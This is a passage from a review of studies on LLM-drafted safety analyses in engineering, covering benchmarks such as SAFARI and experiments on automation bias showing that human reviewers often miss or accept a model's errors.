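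This reversal is partly due to assumptions that differ between the two arrangements. Engineers are assumed to accept all of the model's correct findings when it writes first, but only 70% when it writes second. The model also loses findings when it writes second because it sees the engineer's analysis. A company can avoid that loss by running the model separately, in which case human-first also reaches 0.95 with the better model. It would reach 0.99 if engineers also accepted all of the model's correct suggestions. A strong model therefore makes it more important that engineers take suggestions seriously, whether the engineer or the model works first.

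A better machine may also help less than Siddique's formula implies, because people can reject or ignore correct output. In an example with realistic but invented numbers, Strigini and colleagues assume that readers overlook 14% of easy cancers and 40% of difficult ones even when the software has marked them. Reducing the software's misses on easy cancers tenfold lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Similarly, the experts in Qi and colleagues' study of safety analysis removed a valid hazard that ChatGPT had identified, in which brakes don't release.

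Clinical data support the same conclusion. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In all seven, the final decisions were more accurate than the initial diagnoses. But in four studies, in all of which the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the final decisions were less accurate than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this the dominance trap. In those four studies, when clinicians kept their own diagnosis after the AI disagreed, they were wrong more often than right.

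### How to measure the factors

Siddique calls for experiments in which safety engineers work under each arrangement. A useful experiment could start with two groups and a system whose hazards are well known from years of operation. The researchers would delete ten real hazards from a draft. One group would analyse the system without the draft, and the other would review the draft in the same amount of time. If the first group found 60% of the ten hazards and the second found 15%, the combined factor c would be 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. Siddique's values predict 85% and 14%, a difference that even a small study should detect. A third group could review the draft in 60% of the time to show the effect of time pressure.

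Separating the other mechanisms would take more work. Researchers could measure self-doubt by recording what engineers found before they saw the draft and counting how many of those findings they later dropped. Screen recordings would show roughly how much time engineers spent checking existing rows and how much they spent looking for new ones. Framing would be the hardest to isolate because it involves ideas that never occurred to anyone. Researchers might have to infer it from whatever gap remained after they accounted for the other mechanisms.

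If researchers test reviewers by deleting hazards at random, many of the deleted hazards will be ordinary ones that an engineer notices easily, whereas a model's own omissions may be subtle. Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own flaws by the miss rate on flaws that researchers planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's. A ratio of 2 would mean that reviewers miss the model's own flaws twice as often as the planted ones, so a test with random deletions would greatly overestimate how well they catch the model's flaws.

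The clinical studies allow rough estimates of some of these quantities because clinicians recorded their own diagnosis first. In the counts Campagner and colleagues report, clinicians kept a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong in 64% to 91% of cases, a range that includes Siddique's 0.7 for self-doubt. They switched to a correct AI answer in only 16% to 41% of cases in the five studies with a simulated AI, but in 77% and 81% in the two with a real one. Siddique assumes 0.7 for this as well. The clinicians' first diagnosis and the AI's answer were both wrong 1.0 to 2.4 times as often as expected if their errors were independent, so clinicians and the AI shared some blind spots before either could influence the other.

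These clinicians chose between two answers, so the data don't measure framing or the effort left for an open search. The low acceptance rates may also partly reflect attachment to a first answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their own estimate before seeing the AI's, but leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a mistake. Attachment may be less of a problem for hazard lists, since an engineer can usually add a hazard without giving up an earlier one. It would be more of a problem for HARA ratings, where an engineer who accepts the model's C3 has to withdraw their own C2.

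A single session would not be enough to determine the values. Siddique conjectures that the shadow is strong when the tool is new, weakens as engineers learn where the tool fails, and may strengthen again as they become complacent. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same engineers over several projects.

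## How good model-written safety analyses are when experts score them

Siddique's formal model depends on the share of safety issues that an AI finds, which the published calculation assumes is 0.65. Other researchers have tried to measure how good AI drafts are. Usually, an AI writes all or part of a safety analysis, and experts rate it or compare it with a reference that people wrote earlier. Ratings show how much of the draft is wrong, and a comparison can also show what the draft leaves out, but only if the reference contains it.

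Good studies are scarce. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* reviews 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering. Of these, 26 discuss ideas without fully implementing them, and many of the others use small or public examples. The same faults recur across the studies that tested models: the model-written analyses miss rare hazards, repeat themselves, rely on unstated assumptions and propose weak countermeasures.

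### Rating hazardous events in cars

SAFARI, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, uses 3,000 cases from industrial HARA workshops. In every case, a car produces drive force the driver did not ask for, but the speed, road, weather, visibility and traffic vary. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, analyzed 1,000 test cases, with three solved examples in each prompt. For each case, the model described the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk, then rated exposure, severity and controllability. The standard's lookup table converted these ratings into an integrity level.

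Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, graded the descriptions from 1 to 5 against the engineers' text, and the researchers rescaled the grades to between 0 and 1. To check Qwen's grades, certified safety engineers graded 180 outputs. The rank correlation between their grades and Qwen's ranged from 0.81 to 0.95, depending on what they graded.

Given only the solved examples, all nine models scored at least 0.95 for naming the people at risk. For the causal chain that leads to the accident, the best score was 0.20 (1.8 on the original scale). Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as generally good at writing hazardous events. The judge may have been too strict. Its scores correlated highly with the engineers' scores, but the correlation would be just as high if it had marked every output one point too low.

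For the integrity levels, the main measure is macro-F1. Precision is the share of events given a level that really belong there, and recall is the share of events belonging to a level that receive it. For each level, the two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. GPT-5.5 had the highest macro-F1, 0.261, although it rated 41.5% of events correctly.

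A useless tool can have respectable accuracy but a low macro-F1. Suppose that out of 1,000 events, 600 need only ordinary quality management (QM), 200 belong to level A, 150 to B and 50 to C. A tool that always answers QM is right 60% of the time. Its F1 is 0.75 for QM and zero for the other three levels, so its macro-F1 is 0.19.

Something similar happened in SAFARI, where the correct answers are skewed towards QM. SAFARI also tested chain-of-thought prompts, which tell a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. With these prompts, accuracy rose for at least six of the nine models and reached 53.3%, the highest in the study. But across all nine models, the share of level A to C events wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%, and from 10.8% to 39.2% for level C, the highest level in the dataset. Those events would lose the safety requirements they need, so a company that chose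 its prompt by accuracy could choose the more dangerous one.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules as a baseline. For controllability, the rules give C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within the safe distance. Otherwise they give C0, which means drivers can generally control the situation. The table compares macro-F1 scores, counting each model once per prompt type.

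| Rating | Best model | Simple rules | Model results below the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| Integrity level | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

### Lost context and misjudged drivers

Wu and colleagues read representative errors and found two recurring faults. One is that the model leaves out context. In their example, a car travels at 40 km/h, 33 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h. The engineers wrote that the car unexpectedly produced drive force on a downhill road and hit the vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerated on a straight road and hit the vehicle ahead.

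The missing distance matters for the next step. Suppose the fault accelerates the car by 2 metres per second every second and the other vehicle keeps its speed. The car then closes a 33-metre gap in 3.6 seconds and a 10-metre gap in 1.4 seconds. Many drivers could brake in time in the first case, but few could in the second. An engineer who reads only the model's sentence cannot tell which case it describes. The missing slope is a less convincing error, because the printed scenario does not mention a slope. Unless the full input did, the model lost marks for omitting a detail it was not given.

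The other fault is misjudging what drivers can do. In one case, a car is already slowing from 40 km/h when a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts chose C1 because the driver has room to react, which gave the event level B. The model chose C3, which raised it to level D. This mistake would waste testing effort, whereas a rating that is too low can leave people unprotected. A reviewer with a deadline may also be quicker to question a high rating than a low one, because a high rating creates more work.

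The researchers recommend that experts focus their review on these two weaknesses. That makes sense, but experts also have difficulty with controllability, as the disagreements over the driverless pod showed. A reviewer who doubts the model's C2 rating may be unable to show that C3 is right.

SAFARI also gives the models every driving situation in advance, whereas a carmaker's team has to identify the situations itself. If a model would have omitted trailers from its own list, its score would not show it. The benchmark therefore measures wrong ratings and incomplete descriptions much better than missing hazards.

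### A nuclear analysis reviewed by method experts

Nuclear safety analysts also study how operators might fail in an emergency. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 write this kind of study, called a human reliability analysis, for a ruptured steam generator tube. The model wrote two accident scenarios without plant data, one straightforward and one with several equipment failures and a smaller crew. It then analysed both with IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two outside experts on the method annotated the analysis but did not give it a numerical score.

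The scenarios were technically coherent, although two of the pressure settings may not belong to the same plant design. The analysis had more serious problems. It skipped the accident narrative, timeline and task analysis, and went straight to six ways the operators could fail. The experts did not consider these wrong, but said analysts using the method would define them more broadly. Operators alternate between cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure, so analysts usually treat the two as one event. Two more of the six were already part of that event, which leaves three events. Adding up separate probabilities for all six could count the same failure more than once.

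The draft also used terms from other methods and listed the "dominant failure modes" before anyone had calculated a probability. The wrong terms might do little harm, but a plant could use an unsupported ranking of failure modes to decide what its operators should practise.

An engineer who knew the plant but not IDHEAS-ECA would probably have missed most of these faults. An expert in the method might not notice that a pressure setting came from another plant. A company's review would need both kinds of knowledge, which is harder to arrange than approval by one person.

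Hildebrandt and Arigi conclude that a model-written safety analysis is unsuitable for safety-critical use, but that models could help with scenarios, brainstorming and documentation. They tested one model on one type of accident. The experts did not review a human-written analysis for comparison, and a beginner's draft might have drawn as many comments.

In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) found a related weakness in ChatGPT and Gemini, which did not follow up on their earlier answers when they carried out STPA on their own. This is a serious fault because each step in STPA depends on the one before. A list of unsafe control actions can look complete but fail to cover a hazard that the same model named two steps earlier.

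### Scoring an FMEA

In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) used general-purpose models to produce whole FMEA sheets from diagrams of several automotive systems. They compared the sheets with a reference validated with more than 12 years of functional safety expertise. The models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and classifying components, tasks with clear right answers, and 70% to 90% accurate at scoring severity, occurrence and detectability, which requires judgement.

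One wrong score is enough to spoil the product that ranks a row's risk. If each score is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the share of rows with all three right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

The share is 0.34 at 70% and 0.73 at 90%. The true share would be higher if the errors tended to fall in the same rows. It also depends on whether a 7 counts as wrong when the expert gave an 8, since experts could easily differ by that much.

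Neither accuracy figure measures how many failure modes the models missed. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy report that poor diagrams made the output much less precise and that the models could not reliably devise new ways to detect a failure. In the FMEA row about the AEB status signal, the means of detection was the part that changed the car's design, so a model could extract every signal correctly and still leave the most valuable part of the work to the engineer.

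### Similar text, invalid scenarios

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini each write HAZOP worksheets from the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments, without human help. All four had F1 scores above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios in those worksheets were valid.

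Text can be similar to a correct scenario and still be wrong. Suppose the expert wrote "valve fails closed and pressure rises in the tank" and the model wrote "valve fails open and pressure rises in the tank". Eight of the nine words match, so a simple word count gives precision and recall of 8/9 and an F1 of 0.89, even though the model's sentence describes the opposite fault. Measures that compare words in context can also give a high score to two sentences that differ in one crucial word.

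Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. At the validity rates in the study, about 7 to 13 would be sound, and a reviewer would have to reject more than 20. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, which depend on people following instructions. An expert might have proposed a relief valve where a model proposed a regular inspection.

GPT-4o is old, and current models would probably write more valid scenarios. But researchers who reported only similarity would have trouble noticing the improvement, because the old models' similarity scores were already above 86%.

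*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) describes a similar problem with systems engineering documents. The researchers used three models and three kinds of prompt to generate nine sets of 52 responses each. They selected the set with the highest MAUVE score, a statistical measure of how closely machine text resembles human text. Some parts of this set, which came from Claude, were close to an expert's work, but the researchers also found three kinds of failure in it, often together.

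### Earlier studies and what has changed

Some of the best-known results come from much older models. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 78 yes-or-no questions about three versions of a water heater, such as whether switching on the heater too early could make the water dangerously hot. Both are experienced in STPA, and they independently marked each word of the answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. After discussing their differences, they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

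64% of the answers contained something useful and 59% contained something incorrect, so at least 23% contained both. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have missed the error in one answer, which correctly said that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the water but wrongly added that the valve had no effect on the temperature.

The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 17% and then 36% for the most complex. All three heaters were far simpler than a car. The researchers wrote the questions by combining each control action with the STPA guide words, so the study could not show whether ChatGPT would have identified the dangerous combinations itself. Diemert and Weber found that even incorrect explanations sometimes led them to new insights. A count of correct words does not measure this benefit, which depends on the reader being willing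 to challenge the answer.

*Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), presented at an MIT workshop, reports a more basic failure in a satellite example. ChatGPT could not produce any hazard that met the STPA Handbook's definition. After a correction, it offered "Satellite's onboard processing unit fails to execute command and control operations correctly", which is a component failure rather than a dangerous state of the whole system. ChatGPT still claimed that its new hazards followed the guideline.

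In 2024, Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas guided GPT-4 through an STPA of a search-and-rescue drone and compared the result with a human team's analysis. *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, by Martins, da Silva and colleagues, summarises the study as finding GPT-4 useful for loss scenarios and safety specifications, but weak on unsafe control actions and poor at verifying the team's results. Loss scenarios build on the list of unsafe control actions, so a weak list limits them however well the model writes them. Charalampidou and colleagues still expected the tool to save a lot of time.

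In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, carmakers' safety experts assessed HARAs written by an early tool, using the same verification and confirmation reviews as industrial projects, and reached a similar verdict. The researchers had automated as much of the work as they could, but experts still had to check the results and correct them where necessary.

Newer models follow the methods' formats much better. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Claude Opus 4.8 filled every slot for an unsafe control action, though the tool helped by creating a slot for each type. Thoroughness still varied more than threefold between models from five vendors, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another. Newer models also know far more about specialised systems, as Claude Opus 4.1's account of the tube rupture shows. But filling a slot correctly is harder than just filling it, and the 2026 SAFARI results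 suggest that models that could describe the danger fluently still had difficulty judging a driver's chances.

### NASA's objections

Safety arguments are even harder to score than hazard tables. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 works on using LLMs for safety-case arguments. Only eight described a study of whether the proposed use worked.

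In four of the works, researchers tested models on notation, for example by asking how many elements a diagram of goals contains. The answers are in online manuals, and someone can know the notation without being able to build a sound argument. In six, researchers tested whether models could reproduce parts of arguments that people had written, or people's objections to arguments. In one of these six, a model looked for objections to 58 claims about the Large Hadron Collider and completely matched more than half of the objections people had written.

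Graydon and Lehman give several reasons to distrust such matches. The examples were published before the models' training ended, so a model may have repeated what it had read. They were also small academic examples, whereas a real aircraft project must satisfy several long standards. And nobody knows how many objections an argument should attract, so a study has no firm basis for marking a model down for producing the wrong number. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there was no evidence of an ability that carries over to full safety arguments in any field.

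They also question the usual comparison with an unaided engineer. If a model has learned common patterns of objection from its training data, a company could instead give engineers a checklist of those patterns. A fair study would include a group using such a checklist, which costs almost nothing and contains no invented facts. None of the hazard studies above included such a group.

On cost, they argue that thinking is the hard part of safety work and that automation mostly saves typing. They add that supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people supervise models. They call for experiments on human performance.

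### How tool builders can reply

Builders can answer the objection about training data by testing on cases that no model has seen. SAFARI partly does this because its cases come from industrial projects, but the dataset is now public, so future models may train on it. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* proposes testing on unpublished or newly built cases for medical devices, and measuring coverage, duplicates, unsupported claims and review effort.

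The reference analyses used for scoring also have to be written by people. Martins and colleagues trained a small model to extract losses, hazards and constraints from descriptions of planned systems, and report an F1 score of about 80%. But other AI models wrote 99 of the 134 descriptions and the matching safety analyses, so the score partly measures how closely the small model's output matches that of other models.

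Another reply is that many studies test models in ways no careful engineer would use them. Fraunhofer IKS argues that a single prompt such as "list hazards" does not suit safety engineering because the output is inconsistent and hard to trace. This is a fair objection to applying the HAZOP results to a tool that works in stages with an engineer, but it does not show that the staged tool is good enough. The institute's own tool produced less complete lists than experts did.

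*Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development* (Kirilenko, 2025) is a response from Parasoft, which sells software testing tools. Kirilenko agrees that a qualified person must build and sign the final argument, but wants models to draft text from test results and other traceable evidence. In one example, a model condenses a 50,000-line report on code defects into ten patterns in 45 seconds. Links to the original report would let an engineer check those patterns, but would help less in finding any that the summary missed.

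Kirilenko also says that if a tool saves ten hours of work but adds ten hours of oversight, the company should reconsider whether to use it. Most scoring studies do not record how long a proper review takes, so they cannot settle the disagreement with NASA over whether the tools save time.

### Scoring a draft and reviewing one

An expert scoring a draft for a study only has to find errors and often has a reference to compare it with, while an engineer reviewing a draft at work has no reference and usually wants to finish the analysis. The scores estimate how many errors the draft contains, but the number that remain after review also depends on the share the reviewer catches. SAFARI, for instance, reports how often models rate a level A to C event as QM, but not how often a reviewer would correct the rating.

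Researchers could use the scored drafts to test how well safety engineers catch mistakes in model-written analyses. The drafts contain real model mistakes that experts have already marked. Researchers could remove the marks, give the drafts to other safety engineers under a normal deadline, and count how many of the mistakes they find.

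## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which safety engineers review a machine-written safety analysis containing known errors. Such an experiment would measure how often reviewers catch wrong entries and how often they notice missing ones. A company needs both rates before it can claim that its reviewers will catch a model's mistakes. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports that direct evidence is also scarce in nuclear regulation, where AI-assisted review is still new.

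The closest substitutes for a direct test are experiments in which people used ChatGPT to look for hazards, or reviewed requirements and code that contained planted defects. Experiments on doctors are further from engineering, but the researchers often made the machine's advice wrong on purpose, which few of the engineering experiments did.

### Finding hazards with ChatGPT

Uddin, Albert and Tamanna (2024), in *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design*, ran a randomised experiment in which 162 civil and construction engineering students looked for hazards at the design stage. The students who used ChatGPT identified about 40% more hazards than those who did not. The abstract gives no count of the wrong suggestions students accepted, so the result does not show whether they made commission errors.

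A gain of this size is compatible with reviewers who add very little themselves. Take Siddique's formula for draft-then-review, without time pressure, and a student who would find 48% of the hazards alone. If the draft contains 65% of them, the formula gives

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.48 = 0.68

That 68% is about 40% more than the student would find alone, but the student contributed only three of the 68 percentage points. An expert who finds 85% alone would find less under the same arrangement. The students' gain is encouraging for designers who know little about construction sites, the people Uddin and colleagues wanted to help, but it may not hold for experienced safety engineers.

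*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* is a 2024 registered report, a plan that researchers publish before they run the main experiment. Its design would measure commission errors. Participants receive ten security threats to a software system, five realistic and five bogus, each with a description, its assumptions and the components it affects. They select the threats they consider realistic and justify each choice, and some can consult a language model. The plan and its pilot provide a method but no detection rate. Safety researchers could adapt the method by mixing five unsafe control actions from a published STPA with five invented ones, though this test would still not measure omissions.

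### Reviewing code from a machine's draft

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested draft-then-review on 12 small programs containing 48 planted issues, from misleading documentation to logic errors. One program, for example, converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. Twenty-nine developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience wrote 72 reviews. They wrote a third from scratch, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that was presented as automatic and listed every planted issue.

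| Review | Planted issues found |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's draft alone | 42% (mean) |
| Developers from scratch | 50% (median) |
| Developers starting from GPT-4's draft | 50% (median) |
| Developers starting from the complete draft | Usually 100% |

If the draft had not influenced the developers and they had missed issues independently of GPT-4, they should have found half of the 58% of issues missing from the draft, for a total of 71%. Their actual total was 50%, so they found only about 8 of those 58 percentage points, or 14%. Dividing this by the 50% that developers found from scratch gives a rough value of 0.28 for the combined factor c in Siddique's model, compared with the 0.168 that Siddique assumed. The estimate mixes a mean with a median, and it probably overstates the draft's influence, since the issues that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find.

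Other measurements suggest that GPT-4's draft did influence the developers. Those who worked from scratch commented on 484 different lines of code, while those who started from the draft commented on 371, mostly lines it had already flagged. Reviews that started from the draft were longer, with an average of 11.8 issues instead of 7.7. But two outside developers rated the additional issues GPT-4 had raised as less severe than the planted ones, so judging the reviews by their length could overstate their quality.

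Even the developers who received the complete draft took about as long as those who started from nothing, because they had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. With only 24 reviews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a moderate time saving, but it gives managers no reason to shorten a review schedule when a model writes the first version.

Tufano and colleagues planted issues in the code but no false comments in GPT-4's draft. Developers kept 89% of its comments on average. The researchers take this to mean that most were valid, but developers may also have been reluctant to delete them. The experiment therefore measures omissions much better than commission errors.

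*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) suggests why reviewers may accept too much. Programmers who change unfamiliar code without AI have to understand it first, or the change will not work. Someone reviewing an AI-generated change that has already passed the tests does not have to understand it, and can wrongly believe that they do. The paper presents no new data, but its argument applies more strongly to a hazard list, which has no tests to pass.

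### Inspecting requirements and testing programs

Requirements are more like a safety analysis than code is, because engineers have to judge them as text. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 computer engineering students inspect the requirements for two video games. The documents contained flaws such as vague pronouns, contradictory numbers and sentences that didn't state who performs an action. Each student inspected one document with ChatGPT and the other without it, a week apart.

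The students took about as long with ChatGPT as without it, and their F1 scores for finding flaws were about 8% lower, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. ChatGPT made no difference to how well they separated harmful flaws from harmless ones. Students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% with practice, compared with only about 7% for those who started with it. Broccia and colleagues warn that beginners may learn inspection more slowly if they use a model while learning.

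These results are hard to reconcile if read as plain averages. One group worked alone first and then with ChatGPT, and improved by 12%. The other started with ChatGPT and then worked alone, and improved by 7%. If practice adds p points and ChatGPT adds g, then p + g = 12 and p − g = 7, so ChatGPT would have helped by 2.5 points. But the published figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for ChatGPT use and several other factors. Having only two groups and two sessions also makes it difficult to separate the immediate effect of ChatGPT from a lasting effect of having started with it. The experiment is weak evidence of harm, and the safest reading is that ChatGPT gave these students no clear benefit.

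In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), 30 participants who tested a program with a language model found an average of 6.5 of its 38 known defects, compared with 3.7 for a group that wrote tests by hand. Only one person with the model found no defects, compared with seven in the other group. This is probably because testers can run a test, and a failure gives them evidence of a defect that doesn't depend on trusting the model. A suggested hazard provides no such evidence. Even with the model, participants found only 17% of the defects on average.

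### When the advice is wrong on purpose

Researchers can measure commission errors by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of security repairs, describes an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues manipulated ChatGPT to recommend MD5, a hash function that is no longer secure, to 76 participants. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame the participants' reliance on this advice. Studies of unmanipulated coding assistants gave mixed results. In one with 47 participants, those with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one on four of five tasks, but rated their code as more secure. In another, with 25 participants, the assistant improved security on the harder of two problems.

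Medicine has the largest experiments. Stein summarises one by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), who randomly assigned clinicians in 13 US states to different kinds of AI advice on written patient cases. Accurate advice raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Advice from a systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. If clinicians reacted in the same way to a mixture of the two, the gains and losses would cancel when the biased share was

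2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20 or 4.4 / (4.4 + 11.3) = 0.28

So a tool that gave biased advice in more than about a quarter of cases would do more harm than good. The threshold for safety engineers could be very different. But the best model in SAFARI, the HARA benchmark, assigned the wrong integrity level to more than half of the events, so a company has reason to find out its own threshold.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the control group, which received sound recommendations, scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group that received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%,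 an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, so some physicians could not have been misled by its errors. The trial had no group without advice, so part of the difference reflects the help that the control group received from sound recommendations.

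The experiment most relevant to ratings involved 27 radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had them rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

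Choosing a BI-RADS category is much like choosing between C2 and C3 in a HARA, because both require judgement about neighbouring steps on a scale, and a wrong step can look reasonable. If safety engineers behaved like the most experienced radiologists, they would leave more than half of a model's wrong ratings uncorrected.

In a newer experiment, Xu and colleagues had nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, use an AI tool that explained its diagnoses of skin conditions. Unlike the radiologists' accuracy, the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong and its explanation convincing, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of the study. Medical students, who had less time in practice, deferred more to wrong advice. The radiologists may have done worse than the physicians because they had seen ten correct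 suggestions in a row before the first wrong one. Experience helped in both experiments, which is a reason not to have the newest member of a team review a model's draft.

### What people learn from visible errors

Overreliance on a tool might partly correct itself if people noticed the tool's mistakes and trusted it less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly people react to such mistakes. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

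| Failures seen in ten attempts | Expected reward at that failure rate | Mean bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

People trusted the tool less after seeing more failures, but the adjustment was small. The expected reward fell by 44% from the first row to the last, while bids fell by only 22%. Participants had to write the prompts themselves, so their bids also reflect doubts about their own skill, and some may have bid less because they dislike gambling. Whether the tool failed on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference, although Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple ones to reduce trust more.

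The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not the ability to find its errors. The participants also saw every failure, whereas a reviewer sees only the errors they catch. If 10% of a draft's rows are wrong and the reviewer finds half of them, the draft appears to be 95% correct. A reviewer who gets worse at finding errors can therefore come to think the model is more reliable. The reviewer also won't see any of the hazards missing from the draft unless someone else points them out.

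### Safeguards that researchers have tested

The most direct evidence supports deciding before seeing the machine's advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomised experiment in which some trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing an AI's recommendation, while others saw the recommendation first. Those who chose first were less likely to repeat a misleading recommendation. The benefit came mainly when the AI was wrong. When its advice was correct, both groups did better than people without AI. In medicine, Xu and colleagues found that even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first.

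A worry about this safeguard is that people will cling to a wrong first answer. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes a study in which clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from ear images and then saw an AI's answer. They corrected 384 mistakes and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. When the AI disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 79% of the time. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, they were right only 32% of the time, so they did sometimes cling to wrong answers, but far less often than they corrected them. The AI was much more accurate than the clinicians, and no group saw its answer first, so the figures do not show the effect of answering before seeing the AI's answer.

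For a HARA, an engineer could write down a controllability rating before seeing the tool's, which takes perhaps a minute per row. For a hazard list, the engineer would have to analyse the system first, which is the human-first arrangement and takes much longer. To save time, the reviewer could spend just an hour listing hazards before opening the draft. The reviewer would then have something to compare the draft with, which is one of the explanations proposed for the trainee teachers' results. Nobody has tested whether an hour is enough.

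Explanations have helped much less. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy from its unaided level by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a language model's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. An explanation can persuade a reader whether or not the advice is sound, and this matters for HARA assistants such as LASAR, which gives reasons for every rating it proposes. Engineers, unlike laypeople judging a skin lesion, can at least check those reasons against the design.

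People seem to check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Stein cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors with an automated aid. Following a procedure did not give the same protection. The participants were not engineers signing safety cases, but the distinction is useful for engineers who do. An engineer who regards the signature as a formality is closer to just following a procedure, while one who expects a colleague to ask why the spare computer runs the same software has more reason to look into it.

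A second reviewer may add less than companies expect. Stein reports, also from Skitka and colleagues, that teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag. Two reviewers who each catch half of the wrong rows would together catch 75% if they were independent, but people in a team can each assume that someone else has checked. The finding counts against a claim that two engineers and a safety manager will very probably catch a model's errors, unless each examines the system separately. It does not show how well two reviewers do when neither can see the other's comments or the model's draft.

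In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated and varied which parts carried the label. Reviewers looked at code longer when it was labelled as AI-generated, by up to 60% for one complex passage. Their eyes moved in jumps of the same length with or without the label, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equally thorough reading. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not score whether reviewers found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

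Many participants in that experiment believed they had examined the labelled code more thoroughly. Stein describes a larger gap between intention and behaviour among pilots, some of whom shut down an engine in the simulator because of a false automated alert after saying they would not. A company should therefore not rely on its engineers' own reports to measure how carefully they check a model's output.

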